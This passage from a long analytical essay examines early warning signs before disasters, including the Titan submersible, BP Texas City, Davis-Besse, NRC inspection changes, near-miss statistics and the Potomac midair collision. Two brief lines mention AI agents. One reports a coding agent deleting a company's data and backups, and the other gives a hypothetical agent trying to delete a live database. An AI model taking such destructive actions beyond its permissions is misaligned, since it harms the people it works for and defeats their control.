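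| 2018 | Internal quality inspection | The director of marine operations reported flaws in the first hull and lost his job within days |
| 2019 | Approval by the director of engineering | He refused to approve dives to the Titanic in the cracked first hull, and the company dismissed him |
| 2020 | Scale models of the second hull | Two failed or nearly failed short of 3,000 metres; the company changed the manufacturing method and did not test another |
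| 2021 | Eighteen bolts on the front dome | Staff used four to save time, until the bolts sheared and the dome came off |
| 2022 | Reports from staff | Managers sent home a contractor who had raised the loud bang and other concerns |

OceanGate tested the finished hull in a pressure chamber to the equivalent of 4,200 metres. The test showed that the hull could survive that depth when new, but not how many times it could do so.

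Some safety checks existed only on paper. OceanGate's safety manual provided for a director of safety, but the Coast Guard could not find anyone who had held the post. The manual also had a rule that three "strikes", or significant safety issues, would cancel a dive. The investigators found no dive that had been cancelled under the rule, and staff did not know how the score was calculated.

The bolts are the only case in the table in which the company restored a safeguard. It went back to using all 18 after the dome fell off with passengers inside. Nobody could overlook a missing dome, but the separated layers were hidden inside the hull, under a rubbery coating on one side and a removable lining on the other. This fits Rasmussen's model, which predicts that people correct their behavior after reaching a boundary they can see.

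In 2018, dozens of submersible specialists outside OceanGate signed a letter warning that the company's approach could end in catastrophe. Their professional society never formally sent it, though Rush saw a copy. The dismissed director of marine operations complained to the federal workplace safety agency, then withdrew the complaint after OceanGate sued him. The Coast Guard believes the government missed an opportunity to step in because the agency responded slowly and communicated poorly with the Coast Guard.

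The Titan fits Vaughan's account of the normalisation of deviance less well than Challenger does, though many writers would classify it that way. The Challenger engineers she studied followed their procedures and believed the risk was acceptable. At OceanGate, several senior people believed it was unacceptable, said so, and were soon gone from the company. Rush told an interviewer in 2021 that he had broken some rules. The cost pressure Rasmussen described explains more of what happened, as the company was so short of money by 2023 that it asked employees to defer their pay.

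The dismissals also make one of the proposed signs harder to interpret, because an observer who counted objections at OceanGate would have found fewer once the objectors had left. Employees on the last expedition told the NTSB that safety was a priority and that the biggest hazard was the small boats that ferried staff. An anonymous survey that summer might well have given the company a good score. The number of people who left after raising a safety concern would have been more informative, and an outsider could have counted them.

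### Do safe organisations look any different?

Turner, Vaughan, Dekker and the Titan investigators all began with a disaster and worked backwards, so their cases can't give a false alarm rate for any of these signs.

NASA's records suggest that some of these signs are very common. Foam loss broke a design rule, and managers had learned to live with it, which is exactly what an inspector following the theory would look for. But it happened on four missions out of five, so an alarm based on it would have sounded on most flights. NASA waived the constraint on the booster seals for seven flights, including Challenger's last, and six of them landed safely. The Columbia board also found that the shuttle programme had 3,233 waivers in force for critical parts. A manager would have learned very little from counting these waivers, and more from the board's finding that over a third of them had not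 been reviewed in the previous ten years.

Airline data give a better idea of how often people break rules in normal operation. Robert Helmreich's *On error management* (2000) reports that deliberate violations made up 54% of the errors cockpit observers recorded on ordinary flights, and only about 2% of those violations had any consequence for the flight. Breaking a rule and landing safely is therefore normal. According to the theory, that is what makes it dangerous, but it also means that a broken rule alone is poor evidence of an approaching accident.

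From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, where serious accidents were rare despite the hazards. They described staff who reported small faults eagerly and managers who let the person with the most expertise decide in an emergency, whatever that person's rank. These cases make a poor comparison group for Vaughan's NASA. The researchers picked them because they were successful, and knew the outcome when they did the fieldwork. The cases also came from other industries, and an aircraft carrier and a space agency differ in too many ways for anyone to attribute the difference in accidents to how people treat small faults.

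Deep-diving submersibles allow a fairer comparison. Besides the Titan, the NTSB lists nine that could reach the depth of the Titanic in 2023. All nine operated under the rules of a certification society or a navy, so checking for outside review would have flagged only the Titan. But this is only one failure among ten vessels, and the Titan was also unusual in having a carbon-fibre hull and paying passengers. Certification may have mattered mainly because it would have stopped anyone from using that hull.

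Dekker's account is the hardest of the four to test. If every step towards an accident looks reasonable at the time, an inspector can't identify the bad steps by looking at them one by one. Almost any long-lived organisation has also loosened some limits, often for good reasons, such as better materials or years of data. A more precise claim would be that limits loosen without new evidence. An inspector could check that by asking what test or measurement the organisation had relied on for each change. Lengthening a greasing interval would pass this check if measurements had shown no extra wear, but not if the only justification was that the previous extension hadn't caused a crash.

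### Why project reviews miss the signs

Large projects usually have formal reviews that are supposed to catch this kind of trouble. *Identifying and acting on early warning signs in complex projects* (Williams, Klakegg and colleagues, 2012) examines nine public and private sector governance frameworks, including how often each required an assessment and what its guidelines described as good practice. It confirms the earlier research finding that project managers are not good at recognising early warning signs, and adds that project professionals are not good at acting on them either.

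Part of the trouble, they point out, is that the effects of a decision in a complex project often take a long time to appear. Reviewers working to a fixed date can then honestly pass a project because the problem has not yet affected anything they measure. More frequent reviews would help only if the reviewers looked at something that changes earlier. Even this may not be enough. In the Titan case, the company had the right strain data on its computers, but the people in charge drew the wrong graph.

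### Recent checklists

Several authors have recently tried to turn these ideas into lists managers could use. *Early-Warning Signals of Governance Failure in Complex Multi-Actor Systems* (2026), a preprint from Novometrix Research, proposes "governance stress signals" for public services such as health and housing. They include declining coordination between institutions, conflicting incentives, and decisions that become harder to make. The preprint recommends treating these signals as information and not as grounds for blame, which is sensible, since people who expect blame will stop reporting. The only evidence in its summary is one illustration from the Guelph–Wellington area of Ontario, which may help readers understand the idea but can't show whether the signals precede failure.

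Jeffrey Rachlin and Andy Hyman promote a framework called the Marginal Point of Systemic Drift, which The Next Web's *Monitoring systemic drift may guide the next phase of organizational resilience* describes. It has five indicators, given here in plainer words:

- a system's output changes faster than anyone can independently check it;
- alerts and reviews no longer reflect what the system is doing;
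- the system has little built-in incentive to reveal its own drift;
- the delay between an action and anyone seeing its effect grows;
- the people or tools responsible for oversight depend on the system they oversee.

The last indicator fits OceanGate fairly well. Rush was the chief executive and a pilot, several employees regarded him as the safety officer, and he decided what the hull data meant. But this comparison was made in hindsight. So was the promoters' own published example, in which they applied the indicators to a coding agent after it had deleted a company's data and backups within seconds. They acknowledge in the article that such an analysis can't establish future outcomes.

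The Next Web's article is not an independent assessment either. It quotes only Rachlin and Hyman and reads much like promotional copy. Its text has no sponsorship label, and it is unclear whether anyone paid for it. There is no known published test of either checklist on organisations that had not failed.

Rachlin and Hyman say that their indicators mean most when several appear together, and this claim, at least, could be tested. If the five indicators were independent and each appeared in half of all healthy organisations, all five would appear together in only about 3% of them. But they are unlikely to be independent. A company that is short of money may cut its checks, delay its reports and merge its oversight jobs at the same time, and an observer who saw all five indicators would then learn little more than that the company was short of money.

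A fair test would need raters to score each organisation before anyone knows how it will fare, using definitions strict enough for two raters to agree. "Erosion of independence" is too vague, but "the person who approves the launch reports to the person who sells the tickets" is specific enough. The raters would then probably have to wait years for results, unless they studied an industry with many similar sites and enough small failures to count. Refineries and nuclear plants are the obvious candidates because they already keep records of overdue tests and disabled safeguards.

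## Safety indicators in refineries and nuclear plants

Refineries and nuclear plants have spent decades trying to measure the condition of their safeguards so that managers and regulators can track it. They count overdue inspections, small leaks and unplanned shutdowns. Much of this work dates from after the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, where managers had relied on personal injury rates to judge whether the plant was at risk of a major accident.

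### The wrong number at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at the refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The pressure rose until relief valves opened and released the liquid into a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum overflowed, and vapour from the liquid ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the report of the federal Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

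Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told a visiting BP executive that their injury rate was the "best ever". Accidental releases from pipes and vessels rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The share of safety action items that staff closed on time fell from 95% to 79%, against a target of 90%.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, found that BP had wrongly taken improving injury rates as evidence that its process safety was acceptable. Process safety is the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions. Most workplace injuries come from slips, falls and vehicles, so a refinery can reduce them with better boots and an enforced speed limit without slowing the corrosion of its pipes.

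BP also had more direct warnings. In late 2004 the refinery hired consultants, who surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. They reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and said they had never seen such intense worry among the people closest to the equipment. The refinery's safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. Two days after the plan's date, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might be the best ever. CSB reports that senior executives considered stepping in but did not because injury rates had improved.

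### A pair of measures for each safeguard

A year after the explosion, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), also known as HSG254. It gives senior managers and safety staff at sites with major hazards a method for choosing better indicators. HSSE World's *Introduction to process safety indicators*, a reprint of the guidance, explains its main idea, "dual assurance", as one leading and one lagging indicator for each critical safeguard.

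Suppose a refinery has 400 relief valves and has to test each one every five years. The managers first state that the safeguard is meant to keep the pressure in every vessel below its limit. The lagging indicator measures whether it did so, for example by counting the valves that failed to open at the right pressure when tested. The managers then pick an activity the safeguard depends on, in this case testing. The leading indicator is the share of valves tested by their due date. They also set a tolerance, such as 95%, and if the share falls below it, a senior manager has to find out why.

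Together, the two measures tell the managers more than either would alone:

| | Few valves fail their tests | Many valves fail their tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests on time** | The safeguard is probably working | The tests are too far apart, or the maintenance is poor |
| **Tests overdue** | The refinery has been lucky, or tests more often than it needs to | The valves are deteriorating and nobody is catching up |

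Even together, the counts of overdue and failed tests can mislead, because only tested valves can fail a test. If staff put off testing the valves that are hardest to reach, and those are also in the worst condition, the failure count will be misleadingly low. A low failure count is therefore less reliable when many tests are overdue.

UKOPA (2025), an association of British pipeline operators, advises companies to set the lagging indicator at the earliest deviation they can detect, such as a vessel going slightly over its pressure limit. Small deviations are much more common than explosions, so a change in their rate shows up sooner.

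### Four tiers of events

After Texas City, CSB recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, and the main refinery workers' union jointly lead work on a common standard, as CSB's *Status Change Summary* recounts. The result was API's *Recommended Practice 754*, which sorts indicators into four tiers. A relief valve can appear in any of them:

| Tier | What it covers | Example with a relief valve |
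|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the most serious consequences | A valve releases a large amount of flammable liquid where people are working |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A valve releases a smaller amount in the same place |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Pressure exceeds the limit, and the valve opens and sends the gas safely to a flare |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management systems | A valve is overdue for testing |

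API's standard defines precisely what counts as a release in each of the top two tiers, so companies can be compared. HSE's method lets each site choose its own measures, which may suit the site better but makes comparison much harder. API has since published a fourth edition of its standard.

The drawback is that people outside a facility may not see the warning signs. API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for public reporting and intends Tiers 3 and 4 for use inside each facility. A neighbour, an investor or a researcher may therefore learn that a refinery has had a fire, but not that a tenth of its relief valves were overdue for testing beforehand.

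### Monitoring the assumptions

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who served on the Baker Panel, thinks both approaches can miss what matters at a particular plant. In *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (2015), she argues that earlier work looked mainly for general indicators, such as maintenance backlog, that would apply across an industry. She starts instead from the assumptions on which a design's safety depends. Engineers assume that people will build and run a plant in a certain way, and an accident can happen if an assumption was wrong from the start or has since become wrong.

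Thomas and Malmquist (2018), in slides for an aviation safety conference, give the method in four steps: identify the system's vulnerabilities, list the existing controls and the assumptions behind them, develop an indicator for each assumption, and plan what to do if one fails. Applied to relief valves, the list would include much more than overdue tests:

| Assumption | What to monitor |
|---|---|
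| The valve opens at the right pressure | Test results and overdue tests |
| Nothing in front of the valve delays it | Pressure trapped between the valve and its rupture disk |
| The vessel won't fill up with liquid | How often the liquid rises above the range of the level gauge |
| The valve discharges somewhere safe | How many people work near the outlet, and whether the drum can hold the liquid |

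A rupture disk is a thin metal plate that seals off a relief valve until pressure bursts it. The disk bursts when the difference in pressure between its two sides is large enough. If a disk is designed to burst at a difference of 10 bar, but 3 bar has leaked into the space behind it, the vessel has to reach 13 bar before the disk bursts. In 2006, consultants to the Baker Panel found pressure in that space at seven of eight valves on a tower at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana. Operators had recorded it in their quarterly logs for two years. All seven valves could have passed their tests on schedule and still opened too late. BP replied that the valves had always worked when needed, but that record did not make the trapped pressure safe.

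At Texas City, the relief valves opened but the other assumptions in the table failed, so a perfect record of valve tests would not have prevented the explosion. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range of the tower's level gauge in more than three-quarters of startups, and stayed there for over an hour in nearly half. Operators did not report these deviations, which had come to seem normal, and managers did not look for them in the computer records. An indicator based on the third assumption in the table would have flagged most startups during those years.

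Engineers would have to decide in advance which of the thousands of assumptions a large refinery depends on deserve an indicator, which is harder than picking the right one after the accident report is out. At Texas City, they had considered overfilling the tower and judged it not credible. A list specific to one plant is also hard to test, since no other plant has the same one.

### Colour codes for reactors

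The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tied its indicators to set responses since 2000, in a programme called the Reactor Oversight Process. Power companies calculate the indicators and report them every quarter, and the NRC checks them. Each indicator has a colour from green to red. One of them counts unplanned reactor shutdowns, known as scrams, per 7,000 hours of operation, or roughly a year:

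| Colour | What the NRC does | Scrams per 7,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Carries out only its routine inspections | 3 or fewer |
| White | May increase its oversight | More than 3 |
| Yellow | Takes specific required actions | More than 6 |
| Red | Treats the plant as having lost an unacceptable amount of safety margin | More than 25 |

NRC inspectors also give a colour to each problem they find. In the NRC's *ROP Framework*, a green finding has very low safety significance and a red one has high significance. The NRC uses the indicators and findings together to place each reactor in one of five columns. Lochbaum (2024) explains in *Reactor Performance* that reactors in column 1 get routine oversight, those in columns 2 and 3 get extra scrutiny from a regional office, and those in columns 4 and 5 get attention from headquarters. A reactor in column 5 is not allowed to operate.

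The earlier system rated plants only about every two years. In *Reactor Oversight Process*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the NRC, welcomed the quarterly ratings and described a white indicator as a flag that goes up before a decline affects risk. Whether it works this way depends on how well the threshold reflects risk, and the NRC left some yellow and red thresholds unset because it could not tie those indicators to risk data.

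### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, found a cavity about the size of an American football. Acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the pressure.

By most accounts, the plant's indicators were all green. One of them measures leaks from the cooling system against the legal limit, and this leak was far below that limit. The leak was dangerous because of where the water went and how long it stayed there.

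Signs also appeared elsewhere in the plant. Filters on the radiation monitors clogged with acid deposits and rust, until staff were changing them every couple of days instead of about once a month. Staff also repeatedly had to clean deposits off the air coolers. In hindsight these look like symptoms of a corroding lid, but at the time the deposits could have come from other sources. An NRC task force concluded that the plant's owner had not given safety issues enough attention, and that the NRC had not considered all the available information when it assessed the plant.

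The NRC had known that acid could corrode a reactor lid. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the nuclear industry and the NRC agreed in 1993 that serious corrosion was unlikely because someone would detect the leak first. Under Leveson's method, that expectation would have been an assumption to monitor. A useful indicator would have been the share of the lid that inspectors could see at each refuelling, since deposits covered part of the lid at Davis-Besse.

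The NRC gave the corrosion a red finding in 2003, the year after workers found the hole. The colours were a lagging indicator in this case, although the programme's designers had meant them to give early warning. One missed case can't show how often the colours work, but it shows that a plant can be rated green throughout and still come close to a serious accident.

### Do bad figures precede accidents?

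The Texas City refinery had poor maintenance figures before it exploded, and unusually, they can be compared with those of other refineries. In 2004 it ranked 79th of 82 American refineries for mechanical availability, a measure of how much of the time equipment is fit to run. A regulator who inspected the four lowest-ranked refineries that year would have inspected Texas City, while a refinery picked at random had a 5% chance of being among those four. This is some of the better evidence for any maintenance indicator, but it comes from a single accident, and the CSB looked for such figures after it had happened.

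Audit findings did less to set the Texas City refinery apart. The Baker Panel found that the same problems, especially overdue inspections and tests, recurred in audits across BP's American refineries, so a warning based on them would also have flagged refineries that did not explode.

The panel also published enough data to compare the five refineries. The figures below for near misses and major incidents are annual averages for up to six years ending in 2005. The last column shows the share of operators in a 2006 survey who disagreed that the company investigated process safety issues thoroughly.

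| Refinery | Reported near misses a year | Major incidents a year | Operators with doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carson | 36 | 1.0 | 12% |
| Cherry Point | 295 | 0.2 | 3% |
| Texas City | 1,263 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Toledo | 48 | 1.0 | 36% |
| Whiting | 507 | 3.0 | 13% |

The rank correlation with major incidents is 0.56 for near misses and 0.46 for doubts. Both have the expected sign, but with five refineries only a perfect match in rank would be statistically significant. Near-miss counts are also hard to interpret, because more reports can mean more danger or staff who are more willing to speak up. Reports more than doubled at Texas City between 2002 and 2004, before the explosion, and nearly doubled at Cherry Point, which had no major incident in those years.

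The survey came after the incidents, so it may partly reflect them. It can hardly count as a warning of the fatal fire at the Toledo refinery in 2022, 16 years later, even though Toledo's operators had the most doubts. CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025) mentions that fire alongside Texas City.

Larger studies of safety culture give mixed results. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations*, used a survey of 2,876 people at nearly all American nuclear sites. Sites with better scores tended to perform better in the same year, but the link with later performance was less consistent across measures. With about 63 sites, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.25 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a weak effect.

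In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus and colleagues (2010) pooled earlier studies and found that past injuries predicted employees' ratings of their organisation's safety better than those ratings predicted later injuries. A bad score may therefore partly reflect accidents that are already known. The studies also used injuries as the outcome, and Texas City showed that injuries are a poor guide to explosions.

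Injury counts may not even be a good guide to deaths. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and fatal accidents*, found a correlation of −0.82 between the accident rate and the fatal accident rate in Finnish construction from 1977 to 1991, so years with fewer reported accidents tended to have more deaths per worker. Fifteen years is a short series, and two unrelated trends can easily produce a correlation this strong, but a manager who relies on the injury rate would expect a positive one.

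In *Process Safety Metrics*, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, teaches companies to check their own Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators for "leading value". This is the right test, but few outsiders can learn from it while each company keeps its data private. The IChemE Safety Centre, part of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, recommends leading indicators for managing risk but says they don't predict the future.

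### Too few accidents to learn from

The evidence is thin mainly because major accidents are rare. A hypothetical industry of 160 refineries, each with a 1 in 200 chance of a major accident every year, would have about eight accidents in ten years. If a fifth of the refineries had a large backlog of overdue tests at any time, and a large backlog doubled the risk, on average one in three accidents would happen at a refinery with a large backlog. If the backlog made no difference, the average would be one in five.

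With eight accidents, the result would be significant at the 5% level only if at least five happened at refineries with a large backlog, and the chance of that is about 9%. Ten years of records would therefore most likely produce a null result, even though the backlog doubles the risk. An 80% chance of detecting the effect would require about 63 accidents, or roughly 80 years of records.

Researchers can get more data by studying small leaks, which happen far more often than large ones, but they then have to assume that the same factors predict both. This assumption is more plausible for leaks and explosions than for slips and explosions, since corrosion can cause both small and large leaks.

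The same arithmetic applies to the NRC's vote on 25 March 2026 to reduce routine inspections. Together with changes made in 2025 and others proposed for security inspections, this cuts inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC cites 25 years of safe operation and clear evidence that plants have improved. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the NRC dropped five procedures for inspectors stationed at the plants because those procedures had turned up few problems, and moved their most important requirements into other procedures.

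About 100 reactors operating for 25 years accumulate 2,500 reactor-years. If none of them had an accident in that time, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 800 per reactor per year (at 95% confidence), or about one accident every eight years across the country. The safe record alone therefore doesn't justify fewer inspections. The NRC's evidence that plants have fewer scrams and equipment failures than in 2000 is more informative, because those events happen often enough to measure a change. An inspection procedure that rarely finds problems is harder to judge, because it may be a waste of time or it may find little because plants know that an inspector is coming.

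The NRC plans to assess the combined effect of the changes by December 2028. By then American reactors will have run for about 260 reactor-years under the new rules. Even if the cuts raised a reactor's annual chance of a serious accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, there would be a 77% chance that no such accident would occur by then. The NRC could learn much more by keeping a random sample of plants on the old schedule and comparing what inspectors find in the two groups.

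### When pay depends on the number

BP's bonus scheme shows two ways pay can undermine a safety indicator. Injury rates counted towards bonuses, and managers watched them closely. The closure of safety action items also counted until 2003, when BP removed it from the formula. The refinery's process safety manager said the closure rate had fallen since then. The timing is consistent with a link, but budgets and managers changed in the same years, so the bonus change may not be the whole explanation. Bonuses for the site rose even though three people had died there in 2004.

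An indicator that counts towards pay can improve without any improvement in the safeguard it measures. The refinery's 2005 safety plan said that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". CSB found that, of eight earlier incidents involving the same kind of drum that overflowed in the explosion, three were in no BP database and BP had investigated only two as safety incidents. Dekker (2024) notes that earlier research had documented the problems of managing safety by preventing or suppressing minor injuries.

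Leading indicators are just as easy to manipulate. If 20 of the 400 relief valves in the earlier example are a few months overdue for testing, an engineer can clear the backlog without testing any of them by extending the interval between tests from five years to six. Staff can also tick off a test they have done badly. The consultants at Texas City described a habit of ticking boxes and then forgetting the risk, and the CSB found that staff had ticked off steps in the startup procedure without carrying them out.

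Timing makes the incentive worse. The consultants reported that injuries counted against managers while they were still in the job, but the results of neglected maintenance might appear under a successor. Managers changed often at Texas City, so many of them could probably expect to have left by then.

Averages can hide a bad site even when everyone reports honestly. BP combined its refineries' figures as they moved up the company, so those at the top of the refining business could not see the results for individual refineries. If four refineries have 2% of their tests overdue and a fifth has 22%, the average is 6%, which looks like a mild problem everywhere.

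The NRC checks the figures that nuclear plants send in. The Baker Panel recommended that BP's board hire an independent monitor for at least five years, and that directors and executives follow both leading and lagging indicators. An auditor can reopen a random sample of closed action items, or count every extended deadline as overdue until someone justifies it with test results. These checks make cheating harder, but they work best if nobody loses money or a job for reporting bad news. BP's "Just Culture" policy promised to punish only wilful violations, but it accompanied a drive for discipline, and many employees still said they felt blamed when they got hurt.

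### Too many alarms

Operators in a control room can also have too much information. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion. At about one alarm every two seconds, they had no time to find the important ones on the screen. The refinery had given 87% of its alarms high priority, so the priority levels were almost no help in deciding which to deal with first.

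Many of the alarms in a flood have the same cause. One failed pump can set off alarms for low flow, high temperature and high pressure in every vessel connected to it. British industry guidance now suggests that an operator should get no more than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset, about a twenty-fifth of the rate at Milford Haven. To meet this limit, engineers review every alarm and keep only those that call for a specific action the operator has time to take. They also programme the system to hold back alarms that follow from an earlier one.

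Removing alarms is also risky, because an alarm that is a nuisance on most days may be the only warning on another. Texas City had the opposite problem from Milford Haven. The switches that should have warned of high levels in the tower and the drum had malfunctioned repeatedly, and BP had not tracked the failures. When no alarm sounds, the plant may be running normally or the switches may be broken. Staff have to test the switches to find out, and those tests can fall overdue too.

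## What near misses reveal before an accident

Near misses are much more common than accidents. A helicopter may pass just below a landing airliner, or an AI agent may try to delete a live database that it happens to have no permission to change. An industry that would wait decades for enough accidents to study may collect hundreds of near misses in a year. If near misses have the same causes as accidents and differ only in luck, they are the best data a safety engineer can hope for. Researchers have argued for decades about how often the causes are the same.

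### Heinrich's ratio

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that of 330 accidents of the same kind involving the same person, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers later drew these figures as a pyramid, and many concluded that fewer minor accidents at the base would mean fewer deaths at the top. Heinrich's original records have not survived, so nobody can check the ratio.

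A fall in minor accidents doesn't show that the risk of death has fallen if the minor accidents are of a different kind from the fatal ones. Suppose a warehouse records 240 cases of people tripping and 60 dropped loads in a year, and only the dropped loads could kill anyone. The next year, better lighting halves the number of people tripping, but a worn crane doubles the number of dropped loads. The total falls by 20%, from 300 to 240, while the risk of a death doubles.

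Real injury records have a similar mix. Martin and Black, in *Preventing Serious Injuries and Fatalities* (2015), report that only about a fifth of the injuries in a study of seven large companies could plausibly have been fatal or life-changing. The Finnish construction figures, in which years with fewer accidents had more deaths, are also evidence against the pyramid.

Other studies do find a link between minor and serious events. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used records from more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that sites with more of the less serious injuries were more likely to have a death. *Accident versus near miss causation* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2004) compared the causes of British railway incidents that ended in injury or death, in damage, or in neither. Only three of 21 types of cause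 differed significantly in frequency across the three levels of harm. Wright and van der Schaaf also point out that people often confuse the claim that the ratio is constant with the claim that the causes are the same. The causes can be the same even if the ratio varies from one hazard to another.

Heinrich's phrase "of the same kind" suggests that near misses are best used to assess the risk of similar accidents. A count of dropped loads may well help estimate the risk of deaths from dropped loads, but including tripping incidents in the count obscures that relationship.

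### Weighing each event

Even near misses of the same kind differ in how close they came to disaster. The Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which the American nuclear regulator (NRC) has run since 1979, accounts for this by weighting each event. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes the weight as a conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have led to damage to the reactor's fuel. For equipment that was out of service, the weight is the increase in that chance over the time it was unavailable.

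To calculate an event's weight, analysts take a computer model of the plant and mark whatever failed in the event as failed. Equipment that worked keeps its usual chance of failing, because otherwise every event that ended safely would get a weight of zero. For example, suppose a reactor loses its outside power supply while one of its two backup generators is broken. The other generator starts, but it has a 1 in 50 chance of failing to start. If it had failed, the crew would have had a 1 in 20 chance of not restoring power in time. The event's weight is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001.

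If many events each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming an accident, about one in 1,000 of them eventually will. The sum of the weights, divided by the operating time, is therefore an estimate of the accident rate. Suppose 100 reactor-years produce three events, with weights of 0.0001, 0.00005 and 0.001:

(0.0001 + 0.00005 + 0.001) / 100 = 0.0000115 a year,

or about one accident in 87,000 reactor-years.

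The power failure accounts for 87% of that total. Without it, the estimate would be 0.0000015, or one accident in 670,000 reactor-years. If such an event happens once in 100 reactor-years on average, the chance of seeing none in a given 100 reactor-years is 37%, and the chance of seeing two or more is 26%. The estimate can therefore rise or fall about eightfold by luck, with no change in the reactors' safety. A count of events would be steadier, but it would give the power failure and the 0.00005 event equal weight.

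The real data are just as lopsided. The programme counts an event as a precursor if its weight is at least one in a million. More than two years after workers found the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, the NRC put that event's weight at about 0.006, or about 6,000 times that minimum. Analysts screened out 141 of the 165 event reports that plants filed in 2024 and studied the other 24 (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

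The sum can also count the same risk twice. Suppose the fuel is damaged only if a reactor loses outside power while its backup is broken. Power losses happen once in 20 reactor-years and the backup is broken 0.1% of the time, so the true rate of damage is 0.00005 per reactor-year. In 100 reactor-years, analysts would expect five power losses, each with a weight of 0.001. These add up to 0.005, or 0.00005 per reactor-year. Analysts would also expect the backup to be broken for a total of 0.1 years. The chance of a power loss in that time is 0.005, which is again 0.00005 per reactor-year. Adding the two kinds of event therefore gives double the true risk. Hazards missing from the computer model lower the estimate.

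Minarick and Kukielka reported the programme's first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982). They estimated from the events of 1969–1979 that an American reactor had a 0.0017 to 0.0045 chance of severe core damage each year. The government's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) had used models of how plants could fail and put the annual chance of a meltdown at about 0.00005, at least 30 times lower. The industry's safety institute argued that the precursor estimate was much too high.

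The accident record can't show whether the precursor sum is accurate. The 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island accounts for a large part of the sum, so it isn't an independent check. American power reactors have now run for a total of roughly 5,000 reactor-years with no other major meltdown. One accident in that time is consistent with any rate between about 1 in 900 and 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year (at 95% confidence), and the plants have changed a great deal since the 1970s. The precursor sum is more useful for identifying important events than for estimating the accident rate.

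### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines jet operated by PSA Airlines and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport and fell into the Potomac River. All 67 people on board died. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and the helicopter was following Route 4, a path along the river that passed under the approach to that runway.

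Helicopter Route 4 had a ceiling of 200 feet. The NTSB's urgent March report, *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington* (2025), calculated that a helicopter at that height over the eastern bank would pass about 75 feet (23 metres) below a jet on the normal glide path. The gap was smaller further out over the river. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter's crew had twice told the controller that they could see the jet and asked to keep clear of it themselves, a practice called visual separation. The jet was one of five airliners approaching from the south in the dark.

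Investigators then found records of thousands of earlier encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport. The table draws on the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), and its analysis of the pilots' reports.

| Record | Period | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | Less than 1 nautical mile apart, and less than 400 feet vertically | 15,214 |
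| Radar | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | Less than 1,500 feet apart, and less than 200 feet vertically | 85 |
| Radar, Routes 1 and 4 only | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 500 feet apart or less | 348 |
| Airliners' recorders | 2021–2024 | Cockpit alerts to look out for a helicopter | 5,328 |
| Airliners' recorders | 2021–2024 | Cockpit orders to climb or descend to avoid a helicopter | 78 |
| Airline pilots' reports | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | Close calls, as the pilots judged them | 85 |
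| Army brigade's hazard reports | Year before the collision | Hazards of any kind | 0 |

The two counts of 85 match by coincidence. The airport had about 13 encounters a day under the loosest radar definition and about one every two weeks under the strictest. The radar counts include encounters in which a pilot could see the other aircraft and was keeping clear of it, so many of them were probably less dangerous than they seem from distance alone.

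None of these counts is weighted by the chance that an event would lead to an accident, as the NRC's are. If each of the 85 closest encounters had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a collision, the airport could expect a collision about every 38 years, but if the chance were 1 in 100, it could expect one in less than four years. An official reviewing those encounters would have needed an estimate of that chance to know how urgent the problem was.

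One measure even made the airport look safer than average. From February 2020 to February 2025, airliners near Reagan National received 13.9 orders to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, ranking the airport 114th of 257. But the cockpit system gives no such orders to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, because it would raise too many false alarms there. It therefore gave none where landing jets crossed Route 4. The milder alert still works at that height, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not save those alerts for later analysis.

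### Who had the data

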